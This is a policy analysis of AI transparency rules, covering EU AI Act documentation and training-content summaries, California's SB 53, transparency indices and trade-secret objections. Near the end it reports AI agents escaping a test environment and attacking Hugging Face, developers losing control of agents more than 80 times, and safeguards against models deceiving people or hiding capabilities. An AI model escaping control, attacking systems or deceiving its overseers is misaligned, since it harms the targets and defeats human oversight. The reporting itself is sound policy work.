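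The Court rejected this argument. An EU body may sometimes rely on a general presumption that a type of document is confidential, but it can examine the document itself instead. A company that objects to disclosure must explain how releasing particular passages would harm it, and the harm must be reasonably foreseeable, not hypothetical. A general claim that a model report contains trade secrets would probably not meet this test.

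The judgment helps an applicant more when the authority is willing to release the document, as EMA was, than when the Commission wants to refuse. The Court has allowed the Commission to presume that its files in merger, cartel and state aid cases are confidential, partly because disclosure could disrupt those procedures. The Commission could make a similar argument, citing Article 78, about documents it obtains while investigating an AI company. The argument would be weaker for a report that a company routinely submits when it releases a model, since that report is more like a drug company's application.

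A request can succeed only if the Commission also holds the document. For many models, it may never have asked for a completed Model Documentation Form, so it would have no form to release. It should have more of the safety documents, but the Code requires signatories only to give the AI Office "access" to their frameworks. If officials read a framework on a company's own server and keep no copy, the Commission could argue that it does not hold the document. The Commission may also have deleted older documents, as Article 78 requires.

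An applicant interested in environmental effects might have an additional argument. Under Regulation 1367/2006, there is generally an overriding public interest in disclosing information that relates to emissions into the environment, and this can outweigh commercial interests. The training energy figure might not qualify, because electricity use is not itself an emission. An estimate of the resulting carbon emissions, which the second draft included in its list of technical documentation, would be a stronger candidate.

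It is unclear whether anyone has asked the Commission for a model report or a completed Form, and no EU court appears to have ruled on such a request. A safety framework might be the easiest document to request first. California already requires the largest developers to publish theirs, so they could hardly claim that the published passages are secret, and any dispute would be about what they had redacted.

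## What companies publish when publication is voluntary

The Code of Practice only encourages signatories to consider publishing their technical documentation, and so far this has had little effect. Some large developers publish a lot about how they test their models for dangerous abilities, but most say little about training data, computation and energy, the topics the Model Documentation Form covers.

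### The missing Forms

No signatory appears to have published a completed Form. ODI wrote that the Code immediately led some organisations, including Hugging Face, to publish transparency reports "in the EU's format". But Hugging Face's report for SmolLM3-3B, a small open language model, follows the EU's separate template for training-content summaries. AIAL's *SmolLM3-3B*, an outside evaluation, also treats the report as that summary. It dates the report's last update to 25 July 2025, a day after the Commission issued the template and about a week before the law began requiring such summaries.

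The summary still covers several of the Form's items, so it gives some idea of what a willing developer can disclose. For comparison, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed what OpenAI had made public about o3, its flagship model when the assessment began.

| Item on the Form | Hugging Face on SmolLM3-3B | OpenAI on o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 3 billion | Not disclosed |
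| Amount of training data | 11 trillion tokens | Not disclosed |
| Main characteristics of the data | Six main languages, nine others, 16 programming languages | Not disclosed |
| Data provenance | Eight large public datasets by name, and synthetic data from two named models; no licensed or user data | Very little: 1 point out of 12 |
| Training computation | Not in the summary | Not disclosed |
| Training energy | Not in the summary | Not disclosed |

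Readers can estimate how much computation was used to train SmolLM3, but not o3. By the usual approximation, SmolLM3's training took about 2 × 10^23 operations, twice the threshold the Commission uses as a rule of thumb for identifying general-purpose models.

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because a company that sells access to its model and pays for some of its data has more to lose from disclosure. Hugging Face gives SmolLM3 away and trained it on public datasets, so it had few secrets to protect.

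The nearest thing to a published Form may be the model card for swiss-ai's *Apertus*, which has a section for "EU AI Act Transparency Documentation and Code of Practice". The card also reports 15 trillion training tokens and 4,096 processors, and links to scripts for reconstructing the data. But the developer is a Swiss public research initiative, so Apertus is little evidence of what commercial providers will do when the Code encourages them to publish.

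### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Index is the longest-running attempt to measure what AI developers disclose. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, one point each. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computation, 30 concern the model itself and its risks, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company responds. The researchers drew the original list from the academic literature on transparency. They revised it for 2025, and their advisory board and outside researchers reviewed the result. (Bommasani, co-author of the Code's transparency chapter, is one of the project's leaders.)

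Two researchers score every indicator separately and then resolve any disagreements. In 2025 their separate scores matched 89 per cent of the time. Each company then sees its draft score and can correct errors or disclose more information, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

| Edition | Companies scored | Who supplied the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
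| 2023 | 10 | The researchers, from public sources | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | The companies, in reports written for the Index | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

No 2026 edition appears to have come out.

The rise in 2024 was partly because the researchers kept the same indicators but now required companies to submit reports. On average, each company made new information public on about 17 indicators. Several disclosed for the first time how much computation they had used.

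The 17-point fall in the average score in 2025 is harder to interpret. It can't be read simply as a rise in secrecy, because the questions and the group of companies also changed. Wan and colleagues describe the fall as a reversal of progress, but only nine of their indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were reworked. Many of the reworked indicators were stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, however broad, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. The 2025 group also added low scorers such as xAI. Fewer companies took part, and only seven of the 23 approached agreed to write a report.

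Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points while Amazon, facing the same new questions, lost two. Both companies wrote their own reports in both years, so neither the questions nor the way the information was gathered easily explains the difference. Mistral AI lost 37 points, but it did not submit a report in 2025, so some of its decline may reflect information the researchers could not find.

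### Data, computation and energy

The gaps are largest for the items that the Form covers. Companies earned an average of 15 per cent of the available points for disclosing basic properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, and eight of the 13 earned none. They earned 26 per cent for computation and its environmental effects. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computation and energy their final training run used. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose least about computation for the models thought to have used the most.

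A German benchmark produced similar results. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Bundesdruckerei, the federal printing company, rated 39 models for use in public administration. The researchers turned the items in the Form that the AI Office can request into 20 questions, and gave each model up to two points per question for what its developer had made public. Models received 97 per cent of the points for architecture and size, but only 48 per cent for training and data and 12 per cent for computation and energy. For 33 of the 39 models, the developers had published nothing about training energy.

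The high figure for architecture reflects the sample, which contains many open models, whose developers give up little by stating their size.

The German data also allow a rough test of whether companies that signed the Code are more open. Models from signatories averaged 27.6 points out of 42, and other models averaged 26.3. But a 21st question gave two points for signing, and without those points the signatories' average would be 25.6, slightly below that of the others. Signatories scored better on describing acceptable and intended uses, and worse on data, computation and energy.

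In the Index, signatories lead by 11 points, but without IBM the lead would be about four. Neither result is strong evidence of the Code's effect, because many of the models in the German sample came out before the Code, and the Index team had already gathered most of its information when the Code appeared. The signatories also include more companies that sell access to closed models. The figures do show that the companies the Code encourages to publish were not especially open to begin with.

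### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, November 2026) looks for signs of change after the duties had applied for a year. The study searched public repositories on Hugging Face, where developers share models, datasets and small applications. It included repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. The material included more than 4.2 million repository cards (where owners describe what they have shared), a million discussions and over 70 million records of changes. Two people read and classified every passage that seemed to name the Act.

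Only 1,394 cards, about one in 3,000, actually did. Of these, 1,129 contained statements about compliance or responsibility, typically a sentence or a paragraph long. Some owners declared their model compliant, and others said users were responsible for compliance. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that such statements deal more with who is responsible than with how anyone complies.

Some owners were also confused about the law. One claimed that the Act did not cover a model because its training computation fell below 10^23 operations, but that figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act. In another case, the owners of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said they had retired them partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements.

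The one-in-3,000 figure is weak evidence of non-compliance, because most of these repositories probably have no duties under Article 53. Many hold datasets, applications or small models, and the open-source exemption may cover others. The search would also have missed a card that contained everything on the Form but didn't mention the Act. The study is better evidence for the narrower claim that the EU's documentation rules have not yet given open developers a common way to present what they disclose.

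### Where companies publish more than they must

Although the evidence so far supports those who want a legal duty to publish, some companies began publishing long system cards before any law required it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documentation of five leading models before California's law took effect. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 included tests by several outside organisations and assessments of biological and cybersecurity risks. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 covered the model's tendency to cheat on tasks, its welfare, and attempts to understand its inner workings. Companies have continued to publish these documents. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns them into trading cards, includes recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. For 2026 models, though, it is hard to separate what a company chose to publish from what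 California's law required.

These documents mostly resemble the EU's model report, not the Form, which helps to explain why two rankings disagree about xAI. The Index puts it in joint last place, with 14 points out of 100, while Mamirov and colleagues put it among the leaders, at about 80 per cent. Their scoring gives 45 per cent of the weight to safety tests and severe risks, and only 1 per cent to energy. They also looked at a later xAI model and used language models to do the scoring, so the Index is probably more reliable. Still, a company can do well on one kind of document and badly on the other.

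Commercial incentives explain much of the pattern. Good test scores help sell a model, and 12 of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index published results on what their models could do. Results on risk may invite lawsuits, and only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published them when they released their models. Disclosing data sources can help copyright holders sue, and disclosing the computation used can help competitors.

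Customers, however, can push companies to disclose more. The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risks when they build on it and want to know what they are buying. IBM earned every available point on data and computation, and disclosed that one of its models had cost about $10 million. Publishing such details is therefore possible, at least for a company like IBM. But business customers don't guarantee openness, since Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored 39.

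Reputation seems to have a weaker effect on the largest developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the Index, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad score but have little reason to seek a very good one.

Concern for their reputation can still lead companies to disclose more when someone asks a precise question and publishes the answer. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protected their models from theft, although they had promised the White House they would. After the Index asked about this, some companies disclosed new information, and eight of the 13 it scored now describe their protections. The Code encourages publication, but nobody asks signatories whether they considered it or ranks them on the outcome.

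Voluntary publication works reasonably well for safety testing at a few leading developers and for technical details at companies whose customers demand them. The Form would add the most information on data, computation and energy at the developers of the largest closed models, where voluntary publication works badly.

### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Companies that have promised to publish still decide for themselves when they must do so. In 2023, Google told the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it also promised to be open about how it assessed severe risks, with exceptions for security and sensitive commercial information.

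In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, who was in charge of the product, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental. She said Google had tested the model for safety and would publish a card when it made the model generally available.

Google published the model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. Peter Wildeford of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy complained to TechCrunch that it was sparse and late, and that outsiders could not use it to check whether Google was keeping its promises. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

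Google has some reason to distinguish an experimental release from a general one. Its report for the Index describes launching models in stages, first to its own staff, then to trusted testers and then to a small share of users, and a card written at the first stage might soon be out of date. But a model can do harm at any stage when the public can use it, and people were using this one for weeks before they could read about its risks. The Index, which scored Google on Gemini 2.5, gave the company no credit for publishing risk results at release.

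The criticism may have led Google to publish the card sooner, although Google had already said that one was coming. The critics could not hold it to a date, because the promises did not define what counted as a release and carried no penalty.

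## What companies publish when the law requires it

Unlike Google's promises about model cards, two newer publication requirements carry penalties. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required a training-content summary for each new general-purpose model, and since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety documents. Companies have published dozens of summaries under the EU requirement, including some companies that had said very little about their data, but the largest developers are vague on the points that matter most to copyright holders. The effect of California's law is harder to measure because leading developers were already publishing much of what it requires.

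### What the EU's summary template asks for

The template is a six-page form in three sections. The first identifies the provider and the model and describes the training data as a whole. The second covers the data sources: public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data, synthetic data and any others. The third covers how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". Under Recital 107 of the Act, the summary should be comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed.

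The template requires only broad ranges for quantities. For text, a provider ticks one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The hypothetical 200-billion-parameter model, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, would share the middle band with a model trained on a thousandth as much. Maynard, who compares the summaries on a personal blog, found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in the top band alongside an open model with only three billion parameters. Open Future, which had drafted its own blueprint for the template, complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that it had proposed precise figures but the AI Office had settled for broad ranges.

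The template requires more detail about names, which are the entries an author or publisher can use. Providers must identify large public datasets, their own web crawlers and the most relevant domains they crawled, which for a large company means the top 10 per cent.

The summary is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. According to the European Commission, it should be clearly visible on the provider's official website and appear wherever the provider distributes the model. A provider that trains the model further on new data should update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a significant difference.

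Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish their summaries. These models include Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025. Many will be obsolete by the time their summaries appear, although copyright claims about them can continue after that.

### How the first five summaries scored

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading the summaries. It breaks the template into 242 small questions, with separate ones for whether the provider gives its name and whether it gives contact details. Each question tests one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score.

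The researchers score each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiply it by a weight for the question's importance. They average the results for each section and then for the whole document. They exclude questions that do not apply, so a company that used no synthetic data is not penalized for leaving those details blank. Optional fields count, which rewards companies that disclose more than the minimum.

In January 2026, more than five months after the duty began, the researchers found four summaries and a Microsoft document that looked like one.

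| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, an open collaboration | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

The faults in the first four were mostly easy to fix. SpeakLeash referred readers to outside papers instead of describing its public datasets, and Hugging Face left out a field on synthetic data and used a web page that was hard to save. Microsoft's document had larger problems. Microsoft responded to the question of whether it had trained the model on public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information, and it left out the questions on user data. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant the document to be the legally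 required summary.

The researchers graded each document against the template and not against the training data, so an A means that a company filled in the form well but does not establish that its answers are true. Bria did well partly because it says it trains only on licensed data, which the template requires little detail about. The scoring also has a weaker safeguard than the Foundation Model Transparency Index, because one person scored each summary and another checked the result, while the Index's researchers score separately.

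More importantly, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from the companies they checked first: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, days after the duty took effect, and Google had launched Gemini 3 in November. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that each had published only a very brief description of its data in a model card, much as before. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv in January that they were working to understand the requirements. This is a weak excuse, since SpeakLeash, a volunteer-style project, had already understood them well enough to earn a B+.

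In March, the leading developers still had not published summaries of their training data, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

### What changed when fines became possible

The Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026. Version 1 of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated three days earlier, 30 July. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the study's three authors work, has continued the study's count.

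| Date | Summaries found | Models that seem to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5, including Microsoft's doubtful one | Not counted |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The August figures come from the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), and the December figures come from its *GPAI Training Transparency*. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines influenced the largest companies more than the duty to publish, which had already applied to them for a year.

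All six companies that had published nothing in January now have at least one summary. Voluntary publication of the Model Documentation Form has had much less success. The duty has also led companies that did not sign the Code to publish summaries. Meta has published them for three models, and they get the same grades as most of Anthropic's. In August AIAL could find only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax's. DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent have since published summaries too.

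AIAL gives the six companies mediocre grades, between C and C+ for transparency and between D+ and C for usefulness. The best grades still go to small or publicly backed projects, such as France's Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. These projects often have less to hide because they train on open or licensed data.

IBM and Writer scored highest in the 2025 Index, yet AIAL found no summary for four of IBM's Granite models or two of Writer's Palmyra models. A company can evidently disclose a lot voluntarily and still not publish the official summary.

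The list is preliminary, however. Fourteen of its 46 models are Google's, and Google tends to publish one summary for a whole family of models, so part of the gap may come from a disagreement about what counts as a separate model. OpenAI has a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be lawful if Sol is only a modest modification of Luna. Some summaries may also exist but remain undiscovered. AIAL found several only after following a series of links, and OpenAI's were on a general help page about the AI Act.

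### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), one of the later summaries, is a good example of what a company with a lot to protect publishes when the law requires it. It is dated 2 September, the day before the model went on the EU market, so it was on time. AIAL grades it C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

| Question in the template | OpenAI's answer | Use to an author |
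|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | Very little |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, with no release specified | A possible source, but no way to check it |
| Name of the crawler | GPTBot | She can block it from now on |
| Most relevant domains crawled | Types of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources | None, because it names no domain |
| Commercial licences with rights holders | Neither "yes" nor "no" but "other", with a note on broad partnerships | Very little |
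| Models used to make synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed specialised models | Very little |

This is more than OpenAI disclosed about its earlier model o3. Readers also learn that the training data included more than a million hours each of audio and video, that the latest data dates from August 2026, and that OpenAI may have used people's conversations in ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings. A researcher could use all of this. (One answer is puzzling. The crawling period starts in about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, and the company does not explain why.)

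OpenAI is least specific where the template asks for names. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, published in dated releases. OpenAI doesn't specify which releases it used, so an author can't search them for her own site. The field for domain names should let her check whether OpenAI crawled her site itself, but OpenAI describes kinds of website there instead of listing any.

OpenAI is not unusual in this. In August AIAL found that no provider had specified the websites it crawled, and that most that used Common Crawl had not identified the version. AIAL also objected to noncommittal wording, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content.

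A list of website types does not seem to satisfy a request for the top 10 per cent of domains. AIAL, citing Euractiv, reports that the AI Office is investigating whether companies are complying. If the Office accepts answers like OpenAI's, the domain field will be useless to the people it was meant for. Rejecting them would lead to much better summaries under the existing template, without any change in the law.

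*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules on disclosing data often miss their aims because policymakers pay too little attention to research on what makes disclosure effective. The size bands are a good example, since readers learn almost nothing even from an honest and complete answer.

### An OpenAI release measured against SB 53

OpenAI voluntarily published a safety framework and system cards before 2026. SB 53 added the possibility of a fine for breaking a published promise.

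Within about six weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating California's new AI safety law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In early February OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

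OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not believe the model had that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the system card it published with the model.

| What SB 53 requires | What OpenAI published | Point in dispute |
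|---|---|---|
| How the company identifies dangerous capabilities | Risk categories, including "high" for cybersecurity | None |
| What safeguards it then applies | Special safeguards against misbehaviour by the model | Whether high cyber risk is enough to trigger them |
| Results of the risk assessment | No sign of long-range autonomy | Whether OpenAI's tests can establish this |
| Steps taken to follow the framework | An explanation of why it did not need the safeguards | Whether the explanation changes the rule |

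OpenAI had covered the topics the statute lists, at least on these four points. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI's framework had enough substance to compare with another public document. This is how the law's supporters hoped it would work.

OpenAI's defence has two weaknesses. First, OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Second, OpenAI clarified its rule in the same document in which it reported complying with it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, wrote that the rule's original wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

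The case also bears on whether companies' commitments weaken once they become legally binding. The Midas Project says OpenAI narrowed a safeguard from all models with high cyber risk to those that are also autonomous. If so, and if the change was material, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the changed framework with a justification within 30 days. OpenAI says the rule was always the narrower one and that it merely explained it better. The ambiguity helped OpenAI either way, since a developer that writes an imprecise commitment can choose the easier meaning later. The law therefore gives developers some reason to write imprecisely, though a single case cannot establish that they generally do so.

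Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public action on the complaint appears to have followed.

### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

California Attorney General Rob Bonta did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over a different matter. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it monitored such tests and broke its own internal policies.

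These allegations closely resemble what SB 53 prohibits, namely misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk and failure to follow a published framework. But the caption of the complaint cites California's much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. One reason may be that Bonta wants an injunction as well as fines.

Another may be SB 53's narrow scope. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the attack, and that Senator Wiener regards this as a mistake. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A loss of control becomes a reportable incident under the law if it kills or injures someone. A break-in at a software company can be alarming and still do neither. (Deceiving the developer to get around its controls can also count, so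 there was perhaps some room for argument.)

In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. These are one side's claims, and Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, had asked OpenAI for comment but had not yet reported a reply. If the figure is right, SB 53's framework and transparency reports gave the public little idea of how often this was happening.

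The International AI Safety Report 2026 judged it too early to assess how such rules affect companies' practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a newer report from the Carnegie Endowment, also leaves this question open. It treats the level of detail in frameworks as a choice California still has to make, and says the state needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. New York's requirement to describe safety practices "in detail" may provide a useful comparison from January 2027, if companies write longer frameworks for New York than they did for California.

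### Whether Europeans can read the safety documents

It is unclear whether any signatory has published a summary specifically to comply with Measure 10.2 of the EU Code. The measure prescribes no template, title or place of publication, and AIAL had trouble finding even training-content summaries, for which all three are prescribed. A company might also reasonably decide that its existing system card is sufficient, since Measure 10.2 requires only a high-level description of the risk assessment's results and the measures taken. OpenAI's published material on GPT-5.3-Codex would probably meet that standard, whether or not OpenAI had the EU in mind.

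Much of the question therefore no longer matters in practice for the largest developers covered by California's law. When they publish a framework on their websites, people in the EU can read it too. But the overlap between the California and EU rules depends on the size of the model and of the company, as three invented cases show.

| Model and company | Public everywhere because of SB 53 | Depends on Measure 10.2 or the company's choice |
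|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million | Framework and summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Risks that only the EU Code covers |
| 1.1 × 10^26 operations; revenue of $200 million | Basic facts such as release date and intended uses | Framework and all risk results |
| 5 × 10^25 operations; company has no larger model | Nothing | Everything |

Even in the first case, the public gets less information than the AI Office. The EU Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, meaning a model's capacity to influence people's beliefs or behaviour in damaging ways. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it. A developer could tell the AI Office that its model is unusually good at manipulating voters and leave this out of its transparency report without breaking California's law.

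Outsiders also cannot tell how faithfully the public documents reflect the confidential ones. The AI Office can compare a signatory's full model report with what the same company publishes for California. If a company described a risk as serious in one and minor in the other, the Office would be well placed to notice, but it could not act under SB 53, and its duty of confidentiality would limit what it could tell the public.

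## Whether publication exposes trade secrets or weakens security

Companies that oppose publication say it would give away trade secrets and help attackers. Each claim is true of some items and implausible for others. Rivals would like to read much of the Model Documentation Form, but an attacker could use almost none of it. The details that could help an attacker are mostly in the model report.

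Under EU Directive 2016/943, information is a trade secret if people in the field do not generally know it and cannot readily get it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A particular combination of well-known components can qualify.

The EU Trade Secrets Directive does not prevent the EU or its member states from requiring companies to disclose trade secrets to the public for reasons of public interest. Proving that an item is a trade secret therefore shows that publishing it could harm the company, but does not settle whether a law may require publication.

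### Sorting the items

| Group | On the Form | In the safety documents | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already public or easy to infer | Model name, release date, licence, distribution channels, acceptable use policy, types of input and output | Risk levels and lines of responsibility, if California already requires the developer to publish them | Customers learn these things by buying or using the model |
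| Commercially valuable | Exact size, design choices, data sources and mix, cleaning methods, training time, computation and energy | Development plans for the next six months | A rival could copy a good choice or skip an expensive experiment |
| Useful to an attacker | Perhaps the methods for detecting unsuitable data | Details of safeguards, protection of the model's parameters, hazardous test results | An attacker could see which defences are weak |

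A provider would lose nothing by publishing the first group. In the Form, providers are asked to link to the licence and the acceptable use policy, on the assumption that both are usually online already. The public would gain little beyond having everything in one place.

Some topics belong in two groups. The entry on architecture is very short, and Oliver and Bommasani's example, "a transformer architecture", describes most large language models. The entry on why the provider made its main design choices could be worth much more to a rival, because the reasons may include failed experiments. A model's size belongs in the first group if anyone can download the model and count its parameters, and in the second if the model is closed.

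Cleaning methods, the ways a developer filters and prepares its data, may not belong in the second group. The Form already gives every integrator a general description of them. A company with a valuable method would presumably keep that description very general, and could publish the same one.

Security would improve if more people could see the evidence that a model is authentic. The Form asks for this evidence, such as a hash, which is a short code computed from the model's files. Anyone who downloads the files can recompute the hash, and if it differs from the provider's hash, the files are not the ones the provider released. The Form marks this item for the authorities but not for integrators, who are the people most likely to download a tampered copy.

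### What a rival could calculate from published figures

Harmless-looking figures can reveal more in combination. The invented 200-billion-parameter model used 2,600 megawatt-hours for 2.9 × 10^24 operations, or about 1.1 × 10^21 operations per megawatt-hour. A rival that knows roughly how efficient such hardware is can work back from the energy figure to the computation. If it also knows that the provider trained the model on 2.4 trillion tokens, it can divide the computation by six times that number and get the parameter count:

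2.9 × 10^24 ÷ (6 × 2.4 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^11, or 200 billion.

The accuracy of the result depends on the rival's guess about efficiency. If the guess could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the estimate ranges from 100 to 400 billion parameters, hardly narrower than the band of 100 to 500 billion that integrators see. A guess within 20 per cent would narrow the range to between 160 and 240 billion. The method also cannot find the full size of models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Nvidia's report *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters that uses 55 billion at a time, and the calculation would find only the 55 billion.

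This is a reason to place training energy near the bottom of the second group and to round published figures. National authorities already receive training computation only to its order of magnitude, and a public version of the Form could report energy and the number of tokens the same way.

### Developers that publish nearly everything

Some developers publish far more than the Form requires. Ai2 (2025), an American non-profit institute, released all 5.9 trillion tokens it used to train its Olmo 3 models. The Swiss team behind Apertus went further in October 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's parameters, intermediate versions, training code and data preparation software, and every training dataset can be downloaded with its version and licence.

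These projects show that full disclosure is workable, but they are weak evidence about commercial harm, because a public research project has no market share to lose. Xu and colleagues concede that fully open models still trail those whose developers release only the parameters. That gap may be due to limits on training data rather than openness itself, since Apertus trains only on openly available data and leaves out restrictively licensed material.

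Nvidia is a better test because it is a commercial developer. With Nemotron 3 Ultra it released the parameters and several datasets, including 173 billion tokens of computer code and a collection of synthetic legal data. In one experiment, adding the legal data to a smaller model's training raised its average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7. This gain supports the companies' claim that good data is valuable, yet Nvidia released the data anyway. But Nvidia profits when other companies train more models, because it sells them the chips, whereas a company that sells only access to its model has no such compensation.

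In at least one documented case, another developer benefited from what Nvidia published. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on another language model, its developers trained the model partly on a synthetic Nvidia dataset of questions and answers in mathematics, code and general knowledge. They used the dataset under Nvidia's licence, as Nvidia intended. They also had the data itself, whereas the Form asks only for descriptions of the data and how the provider prepared it, with recommended lengths that total about 1,400 words. A rival that read these descriptions would still have to collect or generate the data.

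### The energy figures of Google and Mistral

Google published energy figures in August 2025, six months after it warned the German finance ministry that detailed disclosure of energy use would weaken security. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. This figure includes the energy used by the AI chips, the computers that host them, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and overheads such as cooling. A narrower method, closer to those of earlier studies, would have given 0.10 watt-hours.

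Google did not quite contradict itself, because the figure covers answering prompts, while the Form asks about training. Nor can anyone calculate total energy use from a median, even if they know the number of prompts. But Google also revealed that the energy used by the median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, from which rivals can infer something about how quickly its efficiency is improving. It evidently thought the benefits of publishing outweighed this, perhaps because 0.24 watt-hours was lower than many public estimates.

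Mistral AI came closer to publishing what the Form asks for. Its *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (July 2025) put the footprint of its Large 2 model at 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water. These figures are presented as the impacts of training, but they were measured "after 18 months of usage", so they may also include use. They also cover hardware manufacturing, which makes it hard for a rival to work out the energy or computation used. Mistral even suggested that companies could be required to report the impacts of training and of a typical response.

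Mistral is much less open about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, compiled for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, quotes the company as saying, "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Mistral's behaviour therefore suggests that environmental figures are less sensitive than data sources, although both are in the second group.

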